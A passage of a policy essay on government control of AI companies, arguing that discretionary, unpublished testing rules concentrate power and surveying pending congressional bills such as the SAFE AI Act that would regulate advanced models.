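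These events show that AI companies are still subject to political control, since a government can stop a leading one within days. But the officials used a power that Congress hadn't designed for this purpose. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Citizens can't easily debate rules they aren't allowed to read, and a government that has discretion over every advanced model under unpublished rules is also a concentration of power. Altman warned about surveillance by authoritarian states, but democracies also need limits on how their governments use AI.

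Congress could replace this discretion with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has passed. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which is close to what Altman and Brockman asked for in November. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.
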